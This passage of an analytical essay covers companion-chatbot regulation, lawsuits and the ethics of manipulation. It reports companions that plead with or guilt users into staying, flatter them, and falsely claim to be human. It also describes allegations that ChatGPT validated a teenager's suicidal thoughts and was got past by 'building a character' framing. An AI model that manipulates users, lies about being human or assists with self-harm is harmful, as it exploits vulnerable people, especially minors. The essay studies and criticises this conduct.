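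The method's accuracy depends on the person who sets up the device. A child who inherits her father's old phone, or borrows her mother's tablet after using up her two hours, may appear to be an adult to every app on it. Australia has had a similar problem with its social media ban for under-16s. Newsom told reporters that children there were "all figuring out a way to game that system" and argued that California's approach to social media was better because it regulates features. But applying feature rules to children also requires knowing which users are children.

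New York requires stronger age checks. An operator may believe a user who says she is a minor, but may not rely on her word alone if she says she is an adult. It must offer more than one method, including one that doesn't require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous, and it must delete the information after the check. An adult who refuses the check gets the child version, which doesn't claim to be her friend or remember her personal life. These rules protect more children, but some adults will have to give up a little privacy or the companion they want.

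Washington doesn't require operators to check users' ages. Its rules for minors apply only when the operator knows the user is a minor or the chatbot is aimed at minors, so they will miss many children who use general-audience services.

### What some teenagers could lose

Some teenagers value these products for good reasons. The committee quoted research in which users described comfort without judgment, constant availability, and company during stress or loss. It also found that companions often complement human relationships instead of replacing them. A grieving boy who cannot sleep might reasonably want a third hour of conversation, but a time limit would apply to that evening just as it would to one he will regret.

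SB 1119 allows chatbots to give children emotional support, such as comforting them when they are upset, but operators must try to prevent chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them. The act also expressly allows information about abuse, neglect and bullying. New York's rules leave less room for support. A chatbot there may respond to a child who brings up his feelings, but if he only mentions a funeral, it may ask how he is coping only if the question counts as a direct response to what he wrote.

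The time limit could end a child's chat while she is describing suicidal thoughts, because California's act has no explicit exception for a child in crisis when her hour runs out. Operators must still refer her to a crisis service, and a sensible operator would keep that referral on the screen after the chat closes. It would be safer to let her finish the conversation as well, and lawmakers could have written that exception into the act.

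Children whose problems are at home may be the most at risk of losing something valuable. The operator is allowed to withhold a warning from the parents if telling them could put the child in serious danger, but the act has no similar exception to a parent's power to cut off access for a child under 16. A controlling parent could therefore remove the only place where a 14-year-old was talking about that control. A chatbot is a poor substitute for a teacher or a helpline, but the child may not have found either of those yet.

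### Free speech and unclear words

Time limits and conduct rules raise different free-speech problems. An official can enforce a two-hour limit without reading any messages, so a court may examine it less strictly than a rule about content. But the limit still restricts children's access to speech, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The conduct rules are easier to challenge in court because, like the engagement clause of 2025, they require an official to read what the chatbot wrote.

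Committee staff argued that the First Amendment may not protect a chatbot's output at all. They cited the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who maintains that an AI has no speech rights of its own and that restricting it raises a constitutional problem only if the restriction affects people's rights. They also cited a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested that protection may weaken as an automated system's choices become more remote from any person's decision. Other scholars the committee quoted accept that the output could still be protected when people carefully shape it to express their own views.

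Under this argument, a manipulative farewell would have a better constitutional defence if the company had intended it. If a designer wrote the message to keep children online, the company could more plausibly call it its own speech. If the message resulted from the chatbot's training data and nobody at the company intended it, its connection to human expression is weak. The deliberate version's advantage might not hold once a court considered the harm to children, and no authoritative ruling has settled the question.

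Vagueness is a separate objection, and it is stronger against New York's law. Atkins (2026), in *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids*, reports that business groups consider the law unconstitutionally vague and too broad. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, said it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). For example, if a student asks which of two opening paragraphs is better, a chatbot that says it prefers the second may have expressed a personal opinion. It could give the same advice by saying that the second states the argument sooner, which probably would not count as a personal opinion.

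The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, which addressed an earlier version of New York's bill, warned that the bill would in effect ban minors from useful educational tools. That seems exaggerated, since a chatbot can explain algebra without claiming to be a friend. But a chatbot that teaches languages could break the law, which prohibits outputs that imply a professional relationship or an authority role. A cautious company might find it cheaper to exclude minors than to test the law in court. ByteDance and Alibaba made a similar choice when they closed features under China's uncertain rules.

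California's wording is also imprecise. Business groups complained that the draft did not distinguish between harmfully discouraging a break and ordinary, good-faith conversation. For example, few people would call it manipulation if a chatbot suggested that a child finish the last maths problem before stopping. The act requires operators to take reasonable measures, so one awkward sentence from a chatbot does not by itself prove a violation. Regulators could reduce the uncertainty further by publishing examples of acceptable and unacceptable goodbyes.

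### Limits that depend on parents

Parental controls usually fail because parents do not turn them on. In January 2024 Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told a US Senate committee that about 400,000 teenage accounts were linked to a parent through Snapchat's Family Center. He said about 20 million American teenagers used the app, so roughly 2% had a linked parent.

Under SB 1119, the same lack of attention leaves the child protected, because the limits stay in place if no parent links an account. A child whose parents have never heard of companion chatbots gets the same protection as one whose parents read every update, provided the operator recognises her as a child. Under an opt-in system, the child with unaware parents would get no protection.

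Because only a parent may change the default limits, some teenagers cannot get a reasonable exception. TechNet objected that the definition of a companion chatbot is broad enough to include general assistants, so the limits could apply to a 17-year-old doing schoolwork. Her parent could raise the limit, but a parent who speaks little English or distrusts technology may never do so. An emancipated minor is legally independent of her parents, and the act does not count them as parents for this purpose, so, read literally, it lets nobody raise her limit.

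Operators also have a commercial reason to persuade parents to relax the rules. The act requires them to promote parental controls through reminders and tutorials, and a message that explains how to set a limit can also explain how to remove one. The act bans dark patterns in these controls, which should rule out a large "unlimited" button beside a tiny "keep limit" link. The ban may not stop a child from asking every evening until a parent gives in. The parent would be responsible for resisting the product's appeal to the child, but could decide without being absorbed in the conversation.

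### What adults keep

SB 1119 gives Californian adults no time limits or conduct rules unless an operator extends the child protections to them. Adults keep only the conditional disclosure that the chatbot is an AI, the suicide protocol and the warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, asked for the bill to cover all users, but lawmakers did not do so.

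Washington's law gives adults more protection than SB 1119 does. Operators must tell every user that the chatbot is not human at the start of an interaction and every three hours, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, including when a user asks. Such a rule would have applied to the false answers that Big sis Billie gave Thongbue Wongbandue, who was 76. SB 1119 requires measures against such answers only when the user is a child.

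There is a good argument for exempting adults from compulsory time limits. An adult can decide for herself that a long evening with a companion is worth the lost sleep, and a two-hour limit that only someone else could lift would take that decision away. The argument is much weaker as a reason to let a chatbot plead with her, because an adult who has decided to go to bed loses nothing valuable if the companion accepts her goodbye. California's rules require operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a user under 18 that it will be lonely without her, but impose no such duty for adult users.

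## Who is responsible once the user has been warned

Even where no statute forbids a companion chatbot from pleading with an adult, someone it harms can still sue the operator under general liability law. The operator's obvious defence is that it warned the user. In American product liability law, that defence is strong against a claim that the operator failed to warn, but much weaker against a claim that it designed the product badly.

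Two lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, make both claims. *Garcia* was settled before a verdict, and *Raine* appears to have had no ruling on its merits by early December 2026.

### Warning defects and design defects

A product has a warning defect if the maker leaves out information that people need to use it safely or to decide whether to use it. It has a design defect if its design is more dangerous than it should be, even if everyone knows about the danger. If a companion chatbot tends to deepen depression in some teenagers and the operator never mentions this, a family could complain about the missing warning. If the chatbot also begs users to stay whenever they try to leave, that complaint is about the design, and a warning would not stop the begging.

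The best-known test for defective design comes from the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law that courts often follow but do not have to. Under this test, a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Courts applying the test also weigh what the alternative would cost and what users would lose.

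A manipulative farewell would do badly on this test. The wellness app Flourish never used one in De Freitas and colleagues' audit, so an alternative exists, and a user who wants to leave loses little if the chatbot lets her. It would be harder to prove that a plain goodbye would have prevented the injury. Memory is a more difficult case. A companion that forgets everything may be safer for some users, but an operator could argue that forgetting would ruin the continuity they came for.

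The *Restatement* also requires a company to design out a risk, if it reasonably can, rather than rely on a warning that would leave a significant part of that risk. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court had reached a similar conclusion in *Uloth v. City Tank Corp.* (1978), after a refuse truck's compactor injured a worker's foot. The danger was easy to see, but a tired or distracted worker can still slip. The court held that a designer cannot escape liability just by warning if a slight change would prevent a serious injury.

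An older rule is more favorable to companies. Under a comment in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a seller who gives a warning may assume that people will read and follow it, and a product that is safe when they do is not defective. Under this rule, an operator might argue that its companion is safe for anyone who treats the conversation as fiction. But people become attached to companions they know are artificial, so a user could follow that warning and still be harmed.

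Florida, where *Garcia* arose, and California, where the Raines sued, do not always require the injured person to prove a reasonable alternative design. The Florida Supreme Court held in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) that a plaintiff can instead show that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers would expect. California also allows this, and under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) a plaintiff there can instead show that the design caused the injury. The company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

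Warnings can still matter under these tests. When a court judges a product by what consumers expect, a clear notice may help the company by lowering those expectations. It helps less when the company has to justify the design itself.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after using Character.AI for ten months. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out her allegations. The judge had to treat them as true at that stage, and no court later tested them.

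Garcia alleged that her son became addicted to the app within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. In one exchange the character asked him not to entertain romantic interest from other women. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. Until August 2024, the app was rated suitable for children aged 12 and over.

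Kevin Roose reported in *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?* (*The New York Times*, 2024) that Character.AI displayed a disclaimer above every chat reminding users that "everything Characters say is made up!" Roose also wrote that Sewell knew the character was not a real person, but the complaint alleged that he was too young to understand this and that many characters insisted they were real when users asked. When Garcia sued, the company announced a revised disclaimer stating that the AI is not a real person, and a notification after an hour of use.

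Whichever account is right, the original disclaimer was about whether the characters' statements were true. It did not mention that a teenager might become dependent on a character. It also appeared only in the chat, where his parents and his therapist, the people most able to act on a warning, would not have seen it.

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. Character Technologies had argued that its app was a service, which would have defeated the product liability claims. Conway accepted that courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products, and cited cases refusing to apply product liability to the content of a violent video game and of *Dungeons & Dragons* books. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's driver app as a product when an injured man claimed that it had distracted the driver who hit him. She concluded that Character.AI was a product where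 Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

Under design, Conway listed the lack of age checks and reporting tools, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. A companion's plea to stay is harder to classify, because it consists of words but may also result from how the operator trained the chatbot. A plaintiff would probably do better to challenge a reward model like Chai's, or the lack of any rule for handling goodbyes, than the words themselves. Conway also said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

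Conway's reasoning shows how narrow a failure-to-warn claim is. The plaintiff has to prove that the missing warning caused the injury, and she loses if she did not read the warnings the company gave or already knew the danger. The defendants objected that Garcia had not described any habit of reading warnings or monitoring her son's use of technology. Conway found no authority that required this. For now, it was enough that Garcia said she would have kept him off the app had she known its dangers.

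Under these rules, an adult who understands the risks would gain little by claiming that the company failed to warn her. If she already knew that her companion was software designed to hold her attention, another notice would have told her nothing new, and the company could use her knowledge against her. She would be left to argue that the product's design was at fault.

Judge Conway also let a deception claim continue, because Garcia had alleged that the characters claimed to be real people and that her son believed it. Conway noted that Garcia had never alleged that her son thought the "therapist" characters were licensed. The judge dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

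In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, on confidential terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective, whether the disclaimer was adequate or whether either caused Sewell's death. Conway's order does not bind other courts, although lawyers can cite it. Goldman cautioned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like Garcia's might give false hope about how such cases will end.

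### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a statement from the family's lawyers, alleges that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

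Seven other sets of plaintiffs make the broader design claims in a petition to have their cases and the Raines' heard by one judge. In the petition, which accompanies the order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), they allege that several features encouraged dependency: a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, constant availability and an insistence on prolonging conversations. They also allege that OpenAI failed to warn users. Both claims are standard for plaintiffs, and the petition was written to argue their side.

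The Raines make a more specific argument about an alternative design. They allege that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Law). They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content (Fortune, 2025). If the family can prove both points, they can argue that OpenAI could tell when such a conversation was happening and had the means to stop it.

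OpenAI could reasonably answer part of this by saying that a mistaken refusal to print song lyrics does a user very little harm, while cutting off a person in distress may leave them with nobody to talk to. The better comparison may be with a chatbot that keeps talking about getting help but refuses to discuss methods, whatever reason the user gives.

OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam's death in a court filing on 25 November 2025. It argued that the full chats showed ChatGPT had not caused the death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). It also cited risk factors that predated his use of ChatGPT. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports OpenAI's claim that Adam had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began at age 11 and that people he trusted had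 ignored his cries for help. If a jury accepts that ChatGPT did not cause the death, the quality of the warnings and the design will not decide the case.

The filing also relied on the terms of use, which barred under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred all users from bypassing its safeguards or using it for suicide or self-harm. In the liability clause, users agreed to use it "at your sole risk", as Asianet Newsable reports, and not to rely on its output as their only source of truth. OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to "misuse" and "unforeseeable use". Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

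The terms and the referrals should be judged separately, because only the referrals could have helped Adam. A crisis line's number gives someone in distress something to do, while a liability clause, which Adam may never have read, does not. The company had also built a system to flag messages about self-harm, presumably because it expected some users to send them, and this weakens its argument about unforeseeable use.

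The referrals are harder to judge. The family accepts that ChatGPT gave the hotline number several times, but says Adam easily got past the warnings by offering harmless reasons for his questions, such as "building a character" (1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, a reposted news report). OpenAI can call this deliberate evasion of its safeguards, while the family can argue that the safeguards were too easy to evade. More than 100 referrals would mean that the chatbot often gave the right advice, but the count doesn't show what the chatbot wrote between them.

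Outsiders can't settle this from the quotations each side has chosen. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says that the complaint took parts of the chats out of context and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December 2025 it added that the family wanted to keep only some of the transcripts sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision.

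On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated the case with 11 others, as OpenAI wanted and the Raines did not, and paused all 12 until a trial judge took over. Five of the eight cases in the original petition concern deaths, two of them of minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

By July there were about two dozen suits. Lawyers for the families told the new judge that the number could reach 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December 2026, describes families still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

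### Why compliance with SB 243 is not a shield

SB 243, the 2025 California law that requires the three-hour reminder, does not protect operators from lawsuits like these, even if they show every notice it requires. Under section 22606, the law's duties are "cumulative" to those under other laws and do not relieve an operator of those other duties. A family could therefore accept that a child saw every break reminder and still argue that the companion's design was defective.

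The clause matters because legally required warnings have protected companies before. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that the federal law prescribing warnings on cigarette labels blocked some state-law claims that tobacco companies should have warned smokers more clearly in their advertising. California's clause prevents SB 243 from having this effect, though a future federal law on chatbots could still override state claims.

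Compliance may help an operator in a weaker way. Courts commonly let a company cite its compliance with safety rules as evidence that it acted reasonably, and the clause does not expressly forbid this. A jury that hears about dozens of notices may also be less sympathetic to the user who dismissed them, regardless of the judge's instructions.

### When disclosure makes advisers worse

A disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person who makes it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this on 147 students in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), a study of conflicts of interest. Some students, the estimators, guessed the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Others, the advisers, examined the jars closely and sent each estimator a suggested value.

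The researchers varied how they paid the advisers. In one group, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. In the other two groups, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. Estimators learned about this incentive in only one of those two groups.

| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
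| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 | $2.27 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $3.35 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.02 |

Disclosure made the estimators more sceptical, and they set their guesses an average of $2.67 further below the advice. But the advisers had raised their advice by $4.00, so the guesses still rose by $1.33. Disclosure was supposed to protect the estimators, but they earned less after it and the advisers earned more.

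Cain and colleagues suggested two reasons why advisers give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisers who expect their advice to be discounted may exaggerate to make up for it. They may also feel freer to exaggerate once they have given fair warning, which psychologists call moral licensing. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same researchers found the increased bias again and reported evidence for both explanations.

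Later experiments show that the effect of disclosure depends on what advisers and the people they advise can do. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found in 2009 that disclosure worked better when people could punish biased advisers. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict tended to avoid it, and so gave better advice. Sah later found that disclosure can reduce bias among advisers who are thinking about a professional duty to put clients first.

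Unlike the disclosures in the coin-jar study, "You are talking to an AI" does not reveal a conflict of interest, and a chatbot is not known to feel licensed by it. Any such effect would more likely occur among the people who design and manage the product. After adding a notice, they may feel less uneasy about a clingy character, or tell themselves that users know what they are getting. No published study appears to have tested this in a chatbot company.

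The later experiments suggest a more useful disclosure. A law could require operators to publish, beside the download button, how often their companions answer a goodbye with guilt, pressure or a hint at something unsaid. Operators can avoid this practice, and might well do so rather than publish the figure. A notice that the companion is an AI creates no such incentive, because the operator can't change that fact.

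### Individual choices and the system around them

Loewenstein has since criticised this kind of remedy more broadly. In an article published online in 2022 in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, he and the psychologist Nick Chater distinguished policies that try to improve individual decisions (the "i-frame") from those that change the rules and incentives under which people decide (the "s-frame"). Both had long worked on the first kind, and they argued that behavioural scientists, themselves included, had given it too much attention.

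The first of their two main complaints was that individual measures usually achieve little. They cited Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos's study of 126 trials run by two American "nudge units", teams that test small changes such as reworded letters. The average change in behaviour was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. The slot machine messages had a similarly small effect, with fewer than 2% of players obeying them.

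Their second complaint was that companies promote individual remedies to avoid systemic ones. The oil company BP, for example, popularised the personal "carbon footprint", which directs attention to motorists' choices and away from the fuel industry. In the same way, a break reminder makes late-night use look like a problem of the user's self-control. If she ignores it, the failure seems hers, even if the companion next asks her to stay.

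Some experimental evidence suggests that small measures can displace larger ones. *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) found that people were less willing to support the tax when they could also choose a nudge towards green energy. The effect weakened when the researchers told participants how little the nudge would achieve. Legislators may respond differently from survey participants, but this result is a good reason to publish the measured effect of any reminder along with the reminder itself.

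Defenders of nudges, including Cass Sunstein, reply that a government can both warn people about a product and regulate it. Some individual measures also have large effects, such as automatic enrolment in pensions, although the line between individual and systemic measures is blurred here because enrolment changes the rules as well as the choice. Others point out that a modest measure may be all a legislature will pass, and that waiting for systemic reform leaves people with nothing in the meantime. Chater and Loewenstein did not want governments to abandon individual measures altogether, but they wanted behavioural scientists to put more effort into designing better systems and winning support for them.

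California's record is consistent with both views. The same 2025 amendment dropped the engagement clause and added a break reminder, so it looks as if the reminder displaced the clause. But lawmakers passed stronger rules for children a year later, so the reminder did not block them for long. Children would have had those rules sooner under the original bill, but nobody can say whether that bill would have passed or survived in court.

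### What warnings are good for

Warning adults about a risky feature respects them in a way that banning it does not. A woman who learns that long use of a chatbot may make her lonelier can decide that the companionship is worth the risk. If the state banned every feature that might harm someone, she would lose the chatbot's memory, its voice and much else that she enjoys because other people react badly to them. A warning is also the only protection left against risks that remain after a company has done everything reasonable to remove them.

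Officials can also hold a company to its published statements. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it promoted ChatGPT as safe although its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). The claims rely on consumer protection law, under which it can be unlawful for a company to sell something different from what it promised. Many of the allegations resemble those Meta settled with states in August, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

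The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI in June, opens with the words "Not so", followed by a footnote to the company's page for parents on ChatGPT's parental controls. The officials have not yet proved any of this, but the suits show how a company's reassurance can become evidence against it. SB 243 may have a similar effect because it requires operators to publish their suicide protocols, which a family's lawyer can compare with what the chatbot did.

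### When a warning should shift responsibility

A warning can fairly shift responsibility to the user when it describes the actual risk, reaches her as an adult before she is attached, and leaves her a real chance to act on it. The rest of the product must not undermine the warning, and the operator must not be able to reasonably remove the remaining risk. Suppose an operator tells a new subscriber that updates may change her companion's personality, shows her how to save her chats, and notifies her of each change. If an unavoidable security update later makes the companion less playful, she may be disappointed, but she accepted that risk on fair terms.

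Thongbue Wongbandue's chat fails almost every part of this test. The AI label disappeared from his screen, the chatbot contradicted it, and Meta could have prevented the chatbot's false answers. A manipulative farewell also fails, because the operator could easily remove it instead of warning users about it, with little downside for those who want to leave.

Children need a stricter rule. A 14-year-old may understand that a character is artificial but be unable to judge how months of attachment will affect him, so a notice in his chat should not make him responsible for the result. A warning to his parents can give them a reason to act, but it shifts responsibility to them only for risks they can see and control, so it shifts none to parents who do not know that their child uses the app.

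Many adult cases will fall in between, and California juries can divide responsibility by percentage, even in product cases. If a jury set a user's losses at $1 million and found her 30% responsible because she had ignored clear and specific warnings, the operator would still owe $700,000 and so have a financial reason to fix the design.

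## Whether a user who knows about the manipulation is still manipulated

On several leading philosophical accounts, a companion can manipulate a user who knows what it is doing, because the user can recognise an appeal to guilt and still be swayed by it. Philosophers who think manipulation must be hidden disagree, but even their view gives little reason to think a notice that only identifies the companion as an AI would prevent manipulation.

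The case for disclosure as a cure for manipulation rests on a short argument:

1. Manipulation is hidden influence.
2. Disclosure ends the hiding.
3. Therefore disclosure ends the manipulation.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Disclosure can be worthwhile for other reasons, such as correcting a false belief, but those reasons don't apply to a user who already knows what she is talking to.

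### What a notice would have to reveal

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give an influential defence of the first premise. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. The influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by examining her own decision. A persuader offers reasons and a coercer takes away options, but both do so openly. People who discover they were manipulated feel played, because they realise they did not understand their own motives when they chose.

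Suppose Paula tells her companion chatbot that she is going to bed, and it replies that it will sit alone in the dark until she comes back. The operator could disclose that the chatbot is an AI, which implies that no one will be sitting in the dark. The operator could also disclose that it earns more when she stays, or add a note beside the reply explaining that the reply appeals to guilt to delay her.

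The AI label leaves out both the operator's motive and its method. Radim Belohrad, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), argues that manipulators hide their real intention. On his view, disclosing the operator's financial interest would matter more than the label, because the chatbot's reply sounds lonely while the operator's aim is to keep Paula online. But she would still have to connect a general fact about the company with one sentence she reads late at night.

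Susser and colleagues argue that telling people they are being manipulated does not neutralise the manipulation, because they also need to know who is manipulating them, how and why. A notice that explains all of this will overwhelm the reader, so a readable one has to leave some of it out. People also stop noticing a technology once they are used to it, which is a particular problem with a companion chatbot they use every night.

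Their account therefore supports the first premise but not the second, at least for the notices legislators have written so far. New York's statement that a companion cannot feel human emotion comes closest, because it contradicts a companion's claim to be lonely, but it does not mention who benefits from that claim.

### Guilt in plain sight

Suppose disclosure succeeds completely. Paula recognises the guilt appeal, knows no one is sitting in the dark, and knows the operator profits if she stays. She still feels bad and stays another half-hour.

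On Susser and colleagues' account, a companion's attempt to manipulate a user fails if she knows about it. They argue that once people know about an influence, they can take it into account like any other and explain their decision to themselves. They also suspect that someone who uses guilt openly meant to hide the strategy but failed.

That is hard to reconcile with cases in which open influence works. Barnhill's workshop draft, *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, describes a father who wants his daughter Janice to save her money. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she takes the trip she has booked to Brazil, and she feels so guilty that she cancels it. Barnhill points out that Janice may be "lucidly aware" of what her father is doing and how.

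Barnhill's draft takes another case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow that comes even closer to full disclosure. Jones is getting ready for his weekly poker game when his wife begins to seduce him. He accuses her of trying to manipulate him into staying at home, and she admits it. If he stays, he knows who is influencing him, how and why, which is everything Susser and colleagues think a person needs to know. Barnhill and Rudinow still regard this as manipulation, because the wife succeeds by playing on what people ordinarily consider a weakness.

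Flattery can also work on a user who recognizes it. Barnhill suggests that manipulative flattery plays on vanity, gullibility or insecurity, and noticing the flattery does not remove these traits. A user may know that her companion praises every poem she writes and still write another for the praise.

Robert Noggle offered an explanation in 1996 that does not require the influence to be hidden. He argued that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. Guilt falls short of those ideals when the person has done nothing wrong. If Janice had embezzled money and her father had made her feel guilty about it, her guilt would be appropriate, so he would not be manipulating her. Paula's knowledge corrects her belief but not her emotion, so she can still feel guilty about leaving something she knows cannot suffer, just as people can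 fear a spider they know is harmless.

Noggle's early account is harder to apply to a chatbot because it judges influence by the ideals the influencer accepts, which is why Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls it influencer-centred. A chatbot may not accept any ideals, so one would have to ask which ideals the operator accepts. Barnhill also relies on the influencer's ideals, but adds that the person must fall short of them, emotionally or otherwise, in a way that typically harms the person's interests or is likely to harm them in the situation. Guilt that keeps Paula awake meets that condition.

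Noggle's 2025 theory, the "Mistake Account", applies to Paula more directly. It counts open pressure as manipulative when a person gives in against her own better judgment (akrasia). Paula thinks she should sleep but stays anyway, so on this account the companion manipulates her. Another user might recognise the same guilt appeal but stay because she decides she would enjoy another half-hour. She makes no mistake, so the companion has not manipulated her, although it may have tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that this explanation of pressure may not convince people. Someone who gives in to nagging, for instance, may sensibly do so to get some peace.

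### Influence that ignores a person's reasons

Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* defines manipulation as choosing a method of getting someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method shows them any reasons to do so. Klenk originally called this careless influence, but renamed it the indifference view in *Rethinking Manipulation* because "careless" suggested someone lazy rather than a clever schemer.

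Under this definition, Paula's awareness makes no difference, because only the operator's method matters. A reward model like Chai's fits the definition closely, because it scored a reply that made her feel guilty as highly as an equally effective one that gave her a good reason to stay.

The definition can also cover manipulative replies that nobody designed, if the operator chose a training method to hold users' attention and did not care how it worked. Susser and colleagues' definition requires an intention to influence someone. If a chatbot had picked up a clingy farewell from its training data by accident, the message might not count as manipulation, even if the user never noticed its effect.

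Klenk's definition is broad enough to cover parents who get small children to do things without showing them the reasons, which Klenk suspects is often permissible. A harmless joke might also count if the operator's model selected it only because jokes keep people typing. A reply can therefore be manipulative in this sense without being wrong, so a regulator would need a further reason to ban it, such as harm or interference with a user's decision to leave.

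Klenk also objects that the hidden account shifts responsibility to the victim. If manipulation disappears when the target notices it, a person who fails to notice may seem partly at fault, and governments may prefer educating the public to regulating companies. His example is Zaire, an online marketing expert who sees more and more ads for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She had no plans to have children and tries to ignore the ads, but she begins to have doubts. More education would hardly help her, because she already knows exactly how the targeting works.

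The objection is slightly unfair to Susser and colleagues. They treat the attempt to hide an influence as central to manipulation, so they could still condemn an operator for a manipulative message that a user saw through. The objection works better against the simple argument for disclosure, which implies that an operator could send the same message every night and stop manipulating people just by labelling it.

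For companion chatbots, the accounts on which manipulation need not be hidden are more convincing. Information can correct a false belief, but guilt and curiosity can influence a user who has none. If a companion hints that it has one more thing to say, a notice can reveal the tactic, but the user may still want to know what the companion was going to say. De Freitas's team has reported that users engage less out of curiosity when they perceive manipulative intent, which suggests that a specific warning could weaken some tactics without making them harmless.

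### Two users who know everything

A user whom a companion chatbot manipulates may not lose her autonomy. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so the claim that a manipulative technology reduces autonomy needs evidence. The philosopher Sarah Buss points out that manipulators usually let their targets make their own choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she also argues that people can reasonably accept some manipulation, especially in romance. Some users with romantic companions might agree. But pressure can still prevent people from achieving their own aims, which is a loss of autonomy in at least one sense.

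Much depends on what autonomy requires. Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin emphasise what a person endorses on reflection. John Christman emphasises how her desires developed, and Joseph Raz emphasises whether she has adequate options and is independent of other people's control.

We can test their accounts on two adults who know how the operator selects a companion's replies. Paula wishes she could stop using her companion, and has twice deleted the app and reinstalled it. Ingrid values her relationship with her companion. She talks to it for two hours most evenings, sees friends at weekends, and would make the same choice again.

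| What autonomy requires | Ingrid | Paula |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement on reflection | Autonomous, unless the companion has distorted her reflection | Not autonomous when she stays |
| An acceptable history of the desire | Autonomous, if she would accept how it developed | Probably not autonomous |
| Adequate options and independence | Autonomous, if the companion does not manipulate her | Depends on the pressure and her alternatives |

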